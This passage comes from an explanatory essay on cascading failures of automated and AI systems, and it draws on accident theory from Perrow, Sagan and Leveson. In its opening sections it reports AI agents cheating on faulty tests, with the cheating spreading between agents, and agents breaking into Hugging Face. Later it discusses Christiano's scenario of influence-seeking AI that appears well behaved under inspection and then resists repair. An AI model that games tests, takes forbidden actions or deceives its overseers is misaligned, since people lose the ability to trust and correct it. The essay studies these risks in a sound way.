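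The cheating habit did not last well, either. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent for notes from agents that had seen no cheat. In the networks that worked on a second problem, no agent cheated. A cascade that spreads easily on one problem may therefore not continue on the next.

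Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that agents can also start cheating on their own. Of 100 agents told not to cheat, 14 percent did, and false proofs spread through their shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents cleared their last 34 problems this way in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. The coupling was tight because the agents' work entered the library faster than anyone with the power to intervene could react.

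### Accidents and plans

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and undesired behaviour seems to have spread among them, though it is not yet clear how strongly. The theory of accidents only partly applies if agents work together towards a forbidden goal.

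The difference is whether the failures have to happen at the same time. Suppose the town's bus depot has three gates, one behind another, and each is left unlocked one night in 100, independently of the others. A stray dog can reach the buses only on a night when all three are open, which is one night in a million. A thief who tries the gates every night and can hide between them can get through one gate at a time, which takes about 300 nights on average.

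Agents that share a goal can also tell one another which safeguard isn't working, and look for a way around another when somebody fixes it. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is then misleading, even if the safeguards are independent, because the agents choose where and when to test them.

Vaid's experiments fall between the two. The agents knowingly broke a rule, and seeing one another's work made this more likely, but they did not need a common plan. An investigator who sees only hundreds of agents taking the same forbidden action can't tell whether they copied a bad example or conspired. The difference affects what to do next, because correcting the faulty test would have removed these agents' reason to cheat, while a group with a plan would still have its goal.

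## Could a series of small failures end in a catastrophe without recovery?

When the FAA's network failed in November 2026, departures resumed the same evening, and nearly all of Waymo's stuck cars in San Francisco eventually drove on by themselves. Even the accidents that killed hundreds of people left the society around them intact. But a few researchers argue that failures like these could one day combine to do damage that nobody can repair.

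### How bad is a catastrophe?

A large disaster does great harm in one region or industry. Hurricane Katrina, for example, killed more than 1,000 people in 2005 and caused over $100 billion of damage. Disasters of this size happen often enough for insurers to estimate their frequency from records.

A global catastrophe harms people across much of the world, as the COVID-19 pandemic did when it killed at least seven million people. There have been only a few in the past century, so their past frequency is a weaker guide to future ones. Anyone who predicts a new kind also has to explain how the harm would spread so far.

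Humanity as a whole has never suffered an unrecoverable catastrophe, so there are no records to consult. Anyone who argues that one could happen has to show that the initial damage would be terrible and also explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

People often use "catastrophe" for all three. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm, which included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Katrina and the pandemic would both qualify, but the United States recovered from Katrina, and the world recovered from the pandemic.

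### Christiano's cascade

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) proposed that problems with AI could build up slowly and then end suddenly in catastrophe. He doubted the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly takes over.

It starts in training, when developers try huge numbers of variations of an AI system and keep those that perform well. Some variations might seek influence, such as money, authority or control of other machines. They would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. It could be common, because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence and only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right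 thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence successfully.

For years these systems would be useful. Occasionally one would fail badly; for example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would deal with each failure while handing more and more work to machines. Eventually society would depend on machines so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together.

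He expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Such a shock would probably push a society already near the limit of what it can survive past that limit. It would also start the failures, because AI systems are most reliable in conditions similar to their training, and a shock takes them outside those conditions.

Suppose a flood forces the imaginary town to evacuate. The bus software has no record of traffic using both sides of the road in the same direction, so the buses stop. The hospital's scheduling software records hardly any arrivals, classifies the day as quiet and sends half the nurses home. Demand for power falls faster than the power company's software has ever recorded, so the software wrongly classifies the drop as a fault and disconnects the district. Each failure makes the next system's situation more unusual. Christiano expects frightened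 people to make things worse too, by abandoning their usual jobs and rules.

Up to this point, the sequence could be one of Perrow's normal accidents, and Christiano accepts that the immediate damage might look much the same. For him, the key difference is that the survivors would be left with "a bunch of powerful influence-seeking systems" that they probably couldn't get rid of. These systems had behaved well because that was the best way to gain influence, but once society can't recover, they can gain more by taking control of what remains. Some of them would therefore have a reason to stop engineers from restarting the machines, as engineers do after an ordinary flood.

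The claim that the damage would be permanent therefore depends on influence-seeking systems, which are also the part of the argument that most needs evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so AI systems can take forbidden actions together. But that is very different from behaving well for years and then exploiting a disaster. Christiano also warned that any precise vision of the catastrophe was bound to be very unlikely. He was defending the general pattern, and the details could all be wrong.

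### Would there be a warning?

People usually learn from small failures, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that such failures will lead to a huge one. Boeing corrected MCAS in every 737 MAX, and US regulators required better valve indicators after Three Mile Island. If engineers keep correcting faults while they are small, a large accident may never happen.

Christiano thinks quickly fixing every small failure could be dangerous. Protecting society against a correlated failure would be expensive, and people might not pay for it until they had a clear warning. If they fix all the small failures, they may get no medium-sized ones to warn them, and the next failure they notice could be too large to survive. Something similar happened in American forests. For much of the twentieth century, firefighters put out small fires as fast as they could, so dead wood built up and some later fires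 were much fiercer.

A repair makes the next failure less likely if it removes the cause. If a supervisor in the town restarts a stuck bus every morning, the bus runs but the fault remains. If an engineer corrects the error in the map that stopped the bus, no bus will get stuck there again. Aviation became safer mostly through repairs that removed the cause.

Influence-seeking systems would be harder to correct. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can catch such a system only while they understand it better than it understands them. When people can no longer keep up, they will need AI inspectors, and Christiano points out that training could make those inspectors seek influence too.

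Society has had medium-sized warnings so far, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan. These are evidence against a strong version of the argument, in which society gets no warning at all. They are weaker evidence against Christiano's version, in which warnings may run out as people get better at preventing them.

### Weakening before the collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does not depend on machines that seek influence. In the decisive kind of catastrophe, the damage comes from a single source and reaches every part of society, and nothing is strong enough to counter it. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

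In the accumulative version, many AI systems in different places cause the damage. Society partly recovers after each disruption, but eventually the problems start to reinforce one another. A government could not prevent this catastrophe with a single ban, as it could a decisive catastrophe caused by one machine.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, hackers can break into most household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts become wars.

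The simultaneous attack on three continents in this scenario would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it is hardly the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh says could be enough. Much of the lasting damage would also come from the wars. She writes that recovery would be extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following decades. The scenario is a reasonable argument that accumulated damage could make a global catastrophe worse, but a much weaker one that the catastrophe would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations.

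In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas separated a hazard, such as a snowstorm, from a society's vulnerability and exposure to it. The imaginary town is vulnerable because it has no drivers left to take over from the machines, and exposed because everyone travels by bus. Researchers who study human extinction have concentrated on spectacular hazards, such as supervolcanoes and nuclear war. Liu and colleagues thought that dull weaknesses might be at least as important, because they could make a moderate hazard fatal. With this approach, the town can reduce its vulnerability without knowing whether snow, a flood or a cyberattack will come next.

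### How could slow damage cause a sudden collapse?

A simple model shows how this might work. Let *x* be the share of the town's essential services that are working. Working services break down at a rate *d*. Repair crews need both electricity and telephones, and each is available a fraction *x* of the time, independently of the other. The crews therefore repair the broken share, 1 − *x*, at a rate of *rx*²(1 − *x*), where *r* is their rate when they have both. Repairs match breakdowns when *rx*²(1 − *x*) = *dx*, which simplifies to *x*(1 − *x*) = *d*/*r*.

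If *d*/*r* is 0.16, the equation has two solutions, 0.8 and 0.2. Normally, 80 percent of services work, and after most shocks the town gradually returns to that level. But if a shock leaves less than 20 percent working, the crews are so short of electricity and telephones that breakdowns outpace repairs until nothing works.

| *d*/*r* | Services working in normal times | Level below which the town can't recover | Largest sudden loss it can survive |
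|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 90% | 10% | 80 percentage points |
| 0.16 | 80% | 20% | 60 percentage points |
| 0.21 | 70% | 30% | 40 percentage points |
| 0.24 | 60% | 40% | 20 percentage points |
| Above 0.25 | None | Any level | None |

Suppose the town postpones maintenance and loses its best mechanics, so that *d*/*r* rises from 0.16 to 0.24. The share of services working in normal times falls from 80 to 60 percent, which is unpleasant but bearable. The largest sudden loss the town can survive falls much further, from 60 percentage points to 20. If *d*/*r* rises above 0.25, the town collapses even without a shock.

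This supports Kasirzadeh's claim that gradual weakening can end abruptly. But residents would probably notice that four in ten services no longer worked, and in the model they do nothing about it. The model also leaves out outside help. In every row except the last, outside crews with 3 percent of the local crews' full capacity could restore the town even after everything had stopped. Whether a collapse is permanent therefore depends heavily on whether anyone outside it can still help.

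### Losing control while everything works

People could also lose control of their future without any accident. Christiano describes one way this could happen in the first half of his essay. AI is especially good at goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep the ones that raise the score. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so a police force run by AI could lower reported crime by discouraging complaints. People would correct the worst cases for a while. As the systems became harder to understand, people would need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI would also pursue whatever people could measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

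Kulveit and colleagues (2025) called a similar process "gradual disempowerment". In Saeri and colleagues' summary, ordinary people have power partly because economies, governments and cultures need their work, thinking and consent. When AI can replace these, strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose much of their force. The town's bus drivers could once bring the town to a halt by striking, so the council had to listen to them. The council no longer has that reason to listen, even if the buses run on time and nobody is ever hurt.

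Accident statistics might improve throughout a gradual disempowerment, so to detect it we would have to find out whether people can still change decisions they dislike. Recovery would be difficult because the people who wanted to change course would no longer have the power to do it.

Christiano also imagines an ending between this and an accident, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces do not carry it out. The leaders try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines.

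### What would have to be true?

The arguments about accidents share four premises: society depends on automated systems, those systems have weaknesses in common, a shock affects many of them at once, and nothing else can do their work while people repair them.

Many people would die if a large country lost electricity or telecommunications for a month. Dependence on AI is newer and weaker. If every large AI model stopped working tomorrow, many offices would lose a lot of time, but most power stations and waterworks could probably keep running. This will change if companies put AI in control of such services and the people who used to run them retire. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill in the automated plants of the early 1980s.

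The evidence for shared weaknesses is better. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. Physical boundaries still limit how far some failures can spread, such as blackouts, which can't cross the Atlantic because no power line connects the grids on either side. However, a software update can reach both sides in seconds.

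Shocks such as wars, pandemics and natural disasters happen regularly. A shock can also cause automation to fail, as the San Francisco blackout did, though only locally. Nothing suggests that any of the November 2026 outages prevented the others from being repaired. A shock that disabled essential systems on every continent would be far larger than any on record.

Fallbacks have worked better in some places than in others. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. In July 2022 a faulty update shut down the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and many people could not call the emergency services. Rogers engineers had trouble repairing the network partly because they relied on it to talk to one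 another and reach their equipment.

Societies have a lot of slack that no plan mentions. Hospitals have generators, neighbours share food, and retired workers remember how to run old equipment. This makes many theoretical collapses less likely than they seem. But slack costs money every year and appears useless until a crisis. Ukraine's power companies could fall back on manual switches because they still had them and workers who knew how to use them, but a more modern grid might have neither.

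The four premises aren't independent, so multiplying their small probabilities would give the wrong overall risk. For example, a town that relies completely on automated buses is also likely to have sold its conventional buses and let its drivers go.

### Everything so far has been repaired

The strongest objection is that people have recovered from far worse than any failure of automation. Blackouts on two days in July 2012 hit Indian grids serving about 620 million people, and power was back within about a day of the second blackout. Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds in April 2025 and had nearly all of it back by the next morning. Trams were running again in Hiroshima three days after the atomic bomb. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and European societies survived it.

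Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is much more connected than any past civilisation. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is at least as good an example of recovery. The same connections that spread the virus let scientists share its genetic sequence within weeks of the first reports, and several vaccines were ready within a year.

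Recovery has usually depended on places that were still working. France and Morocco sent electricity to Spain while it restarted its power stations. The Norse settlements in Greenland, which had survived for more than four centuries, died out in the fifteenth century after the climate cooled and trade with Europe dwindled. Historians disagree about which cause mattered most, but by then few ships were coming that could have brought help. If essential systems failed everywhere, no place would be left to help the others recover.

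Even that would not make a collapse permanent. The Inuit went on living in Greenland because they did not depend on the things the Norse had lost. Many communities today could feed themselves without computers, and libraries would still hold the knowledge to rebuild. Billions of people might die in such a collapse, and recovery might take centuries, but it would probably happen eventually unless something kept preventing it.

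Small failures could lead to a catastrophe without recovery in at least two ways. One is a nuclear war, which might have begun in 1983 if a less sceptical officer than Petrov had passed on the false alarm. The other is Christiano's scenario, in which machines resist attempts at repair. In both cases, small failures start the sequence, but weapons or hostile machines do most of the lasting damage. Experts disagree about whether humanity could recover from a full nuclear war.

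### Is a capable AI with a wrong goal more dangerous?

Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of existential risk. Some people who accept it object instead that accidents distract from a greater danger. Unlike a stuck valve, a very capable AI with a wrong goal could choose its moment, hide its preparations, try again after a failure and attack the repair crews. Such an AI could therefore account for most of the risk of a permanent loss even if ordinary accidents caused nearly all the outages.

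This objection is persuasive if such an AI is likely to exist, which is unsettled. The experiments by Hägele and colleagues do not settle it, because none included a model with a hidden goal. For Christiano, the importance of accidents depends on how fast AI progresses. He imagined AI spreading through the economy over years, but wrote that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the sudden takeover scenario he had criticised.

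The two dangers also overlap. A society with no fallback is vulnerable to both a faulty update and a hostile machine, and an accident could give a machine with a wrong goal the opportunity it needed. But engineers who look only for accidents could miss a machine that has a wrong goal and behaves perfectly whenever they test it.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in their field, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the five probabilities adding up to 100%.

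One of the 24 risks was "multi-agent risks", meaning harm from interactions between AI systems, including conflict, collusion and cascading failures. About 40 percent of the experts said they had relevant expertise. The experts gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even in a scenario where companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. Only five risks were above 10 percent, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so their chance was between 5 and 10 percent. The experts expected more severe harm without those efforts.

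A chance of at least 1 in 20 within five years is alarming, but it also covers recoverable disasters. The survey's highest level of harm ranges from a $100 billion loss to a threat to humanity's existence, and the results don't separate them. Saeri and colleagues report that an earlier forecasting tournament, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. They also caution that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

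MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that we also can't add up the 24 risks, because they overlap and may affect one another. If each risk independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 percent (1 − 0.95^24). If they all described the same few events, it could be close to 5 percent.

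One of the experts feared that we would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that we could not "just turn it off" and look for the fault. Another called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own, and thought transparency and controls on individual systems could deal with many of the dangers. A third, writing about unreliable AI in general, thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile systems supported national infrastructure or defence without a fallback.

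## Can accidents of this kind be prevented?

The experts who worried about interacting AI agents said some precautions might be missing, such as a way to switch the agents off or a fallback if they fail. Accident researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much precautions can achieve, and Charles Perrow thought they would never be enough for some technologies.

### Perrow's case for giving up some technologies

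In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he judged that their inevitable risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He wanted tighter limits on genetic engineering and some shipping, and thought modest improvements would be enough for chemical plants, airliners and mines.

Perrow's main argument was that some systems, such as nuclear power stations, need two kinds of management that no organisation can provide at once. They have interactive complexity, which means that failures combine in ways no procedure covers, so the people on the spot need freedom to improvise. They are also tightly coupled, which leaves no time to improvise, so everyone has to follow a central plan.

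Perrow did not expect regulators to prevent such accidents. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) gives the example of a Union Carbide chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia. After a leak at the company's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, US inspectors visited the West Virginia plant and approved it. Nine months later, a leak there put about 135 people in hospital. The inspectors came back and found "an accident waiting to happen".

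### The aircraft carrier as a counterexample

Researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that ought to have had such accidents but hadn't. They chose air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and the flight decks of US aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on the carriers. Jets landed on a short, pitching deck among fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew were about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months.

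The researchers thought this turnover helped. New people were always arriving, so everyone was always teaching or learning, and people kept questioning the usual way of doing things. Long-serving petty officers moved between ships and took their knowledge with them. When the navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly rose.

The carriers also seemed to combine the two styles of management that Perrow thought incompatible. On paper they had a strict chain of command, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop the flying if he saw a danger. His superiors did not punish him if he was wrong.

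Organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents became known as high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and two colleagues later identified five habits that these organisations share. The organisations look for signs of failure even when all is well, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, practise recovering from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes a summary of the underlying belief that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

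Nancy Leveson, the engineer who treats safety as a control problem, thinks neither side chose its examples well. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that air traffic control is safe because engineers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Air traffic control therefore doesn't show that good management can make a tightly coupled system safe.

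The sailor's power to stop a landing is also a special case. A jet that doesn't land can usually circle and try again, since there is little other traffic at sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway. Leveson and colleagues mention recent near misses of this kind. Letting people on the spot stop an operation works best when stopping is safe and they don't need to know what is happening elsewhere.

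The Berkeley researchers also studied only successful organisations, and some that failed may have had the same habits. The carriers had advantages that most companies lack: the technology changed slowly, the crews understood it almost completely, and in peacetime the navy could cancel a day's flying without losing much, whereas a chemical company loses money every hour that production is stopped.

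### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories using a case that seemed to favour the more optimistic one, high-reliability theory. The United States had kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. High-reliability theory predicted that the archives would contain evidence of backups that worked and organisations that learned from their mistakes, while Perrow's theory predicted evidence of many near misses, some of them caused by the safeguards.

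Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, found more support for Perrow. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

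Three days later, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of an imaginary attack when a real satellite came over the horizon. The air force had only recently turned this radar towards Cuba, as an extra safeguard.

In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, after seat cushions caught fire beside a heating vent. The bomber was monitoring an early-warning radar station so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack or a broken cable. If the bomber had crashed into the station, commanders could have lost contact with both at once, as they expected to in an attack.

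*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety". He did not think the people in charge were incompetent. But Leveson and colleagues point out that a collection of near misses may show either how lucky people were or how well the defences worked. The officer with the headlights, for example, was the kind of person a high-reliability organisation depends on.

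### How could anyone prove Perrow wrong?

Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, partly because its reasoning can be circular. In a note that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity by how often they had accidents. His supporters can also say that a complex system with no accidents hasn't had one yet.

Leveson and colleagues also object that the accident records do not match Perrow's chart. Airliners are in the dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining, which he considered loosely coupled, has killed a great many people. The objection is weaker than it seems, because Perrow was predicting one kind of accident. When a falling roof kills a miner, the cause is usually a single failure, which Perrow's theory is not meant to explain.

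The word "inevitable" causes much of the confusion because it leaves out how long an accident is likely to take. Any risk that stays above zero will almost certainly produce an accident eventually. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 in 100 each year. The United States and Russia have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years, and the chance of getting through that period without such a war would be 46 percent. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be 93 percent. The absence of such a war so far is consistent with both risks, although one is ten times the other. An organisation that cut the yearly risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would have achieved a great deal, even though Perrow could still call the accident inevitable.

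### When another safeguard makes things worse

Adding a safeguard is the simplest way to reduce a risk, but Perrow and Sagan both warned that it can increase the risk instead. A shared cause of failure made the town's fourth tunnel pump nearly useless, and in other systems an extra part can do harm.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applies this to guards at nuclear sites. It illustrates the point with jet engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for example by starting a fire. Suppose any one engine can keep the aircraft flying and each engine fails on 1 percent of flights, a rate far too high for a real jet. Each engine then has a 0.4 percent chance per flight of destroying all the others.

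| Engines | Chance of losing all power on a flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1.6% |

A second engine makes an aircraft safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than having only one. Boeing used this kind of calculation when it gave the 777 two engines. The best number of engines depends on how often one engine's failure destroys everything, which is hard to estimate because such failures are rare.

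*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes cases in which backups failed together. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, which glided until the pilots could restart them. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three systems that moved its control surfaces. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket and its backup, which ran the same software, both shut down when they received a number too large for them to handle.

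Backups also add complexity, because something has to detect a failure and switch to the spare, and that mechanism can fail too. Engineers can't keep adding a backup for each switch, so some part always "just has to work", as Downer notes. Safety devices can also cause accidents. In October 1966, one broke loose inside Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

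People can cancel out a safeguard by becoming less careful. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that each relied on the others. He adds that the most dedicated workers may defeat a safeguard to get their work done, for example by propping open a locked door.

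A backup can also encourage people to take bigger risks. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, managers at the company that made the boosters withdrew their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber ring. The cold had stiffened both rings. Sagan thinks confidence in the backup explains the decision better than Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, but the two explanations fit together well, because years of damage without an accident would have made the second ring look more dependable.

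None of this means the town should remove its second pump. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a site that kept adding guards and found support for only two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Leveson and colleagues would first try to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a poisonous chemical with a harmless one or by shaping plugs so nobody can connect the wrong wires. When that isn't possible, engineers can slow a failure or limit its spread.

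### Pausing the market

In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already falling, dropped another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that at 2:32 p.m. a fund had begun selling $4.1 billion of contracts whose value follows the US stock market. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

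High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Each program was following its instructions. Others have since disputed how much the fund mattered, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. Some sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing and the contrast with individual shares make this likely.

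Regulators soon introduced trading pauses for individual shares, but these caused problems of their own. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 pauses, many in funds that own a mixture of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund while some prices were missing. China had worse results in January 2016 with a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The two limits were so close that traders seem to have rushed to sell before the market reached the second. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and officials withdrew the rule. A pause helps when people can use it to find out what is happening, but it can speed up a panic if they fear being unable to sell.

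### Releasing to a few machines first

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did so much damage because the company sent it to all its customers at once. The update contained instructions for CrowdStrike's security software to recognise a new kind of attack. These referred to a 21st piece of information, but the software supplied only 20, so it tried to read something that wasn't there. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. Earlier tests had not caught the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item.

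CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The company already let customers delay new versions of its program, but it did not let them delay updates of this kind, which it treated more like data.

CrowdStrike now releases its updates in stages. If 1 percent of the 8.5 million affected computers had received the faulty update first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. The crashes were immediate, so a short wait would have been enough. But when a security update is delayed, the customers who receive it last remain exposed for longer to the attack it is meant to stop.

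Staged release also works less well against faults that appear late or only at scale. Waymo's requests for confirmation had caused no trouble in small power cuts. *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, gives the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. Researchers eventually found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently, and which thousands of ordinary games might never have revealed.

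### Keeping another way to do the work

When a failure can't be stopped in time, people may still be able to do the work another way, as Ukraine's electricity workers did in 2015. In March 2019 criminals locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company disconnected its plants from one another, and workers, including some who came back from retirement, ran many of them by hand from printed orders. The smelters kept working almost normally, but other parts of the business slowed badly and the attack cost tens of millions of dollars.

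A manual fallback is expensive because a company has to pay for regular drills as well as the old equipment. But the fallback may not need to replace the whole automated system. The imaginary town could keep 50 buses with steering wheels and enough part-time drivers to take patients to hospital, and accept that commuters would have to walk.

Another option is to buy from more than one supplier. After the Rogers failure in Canada, Interac, which runs the country's debit payments, added a second network supplier. Organisations that used other security software escaped the CrowdStrike failure.

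Different products can still share faults. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The students had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Mixing suppliers can also create new faults. L3Harris says this happened in the FAA's network, where two types of router proved incompatible.

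### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning TWA's.

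Partly because of this crash, the US set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can punish them. The FAA also waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends out warnings when its analysts find a hazard.

The reporting system costs little compared with a crash, but regulators have to waive some penalties. It is hard to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same years. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, because it can rise when pilots become more honest. A report also does no good if nobody acts on it, as happened with Bert Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island.

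### Could an AI company be a high-reliability organisation?

In 2015, Thomas Dietterich said that the biggest risk of AI was that it might not work. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he considers what the research on aircraft carriers means for AI, and argues that in risky work, the people and the AI together should meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation. He says the AI should watch for anomalies and near misses, detect when a problem is beyond its expertise, and pass problems to the right person.

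He also argues that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot reach that standard. He gives the example of face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. The system identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check each alarm might use such a system safely, but an officer with a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, could not. This is a modest form of Perrow's advice to give up some systems, because it rules out only a particular use of the technology.

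Dietterich also wants AI to monitor people for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations. That could have helped at NASA before the *Challenger* launch. But the jet at the busy airport shows that this power is safe only where stopping is safe, and people would soon learn to override an AI that often raised false alarms.

An AI company also lacks most of the advantages the carriers had. It replaces its models several times a year, does not fully understand how they work and loses customers if it falls behind. *Organizational Risks* describes how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model. The model learned overnight to produce sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. A carrier's crew would have had somebody on watch. Companies can easily adopt that habit, but better management can't give them a complete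 understanding of their technology. *Organizational Risks* recommends high-reliability practices but warns that they are "not a panacea".

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers use several techniques for alignment, which means making an AI system behave as people intend. They hope that if one technique fails, another will work. This is defence in depth, and its value depends on whether the techniques share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques:

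- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
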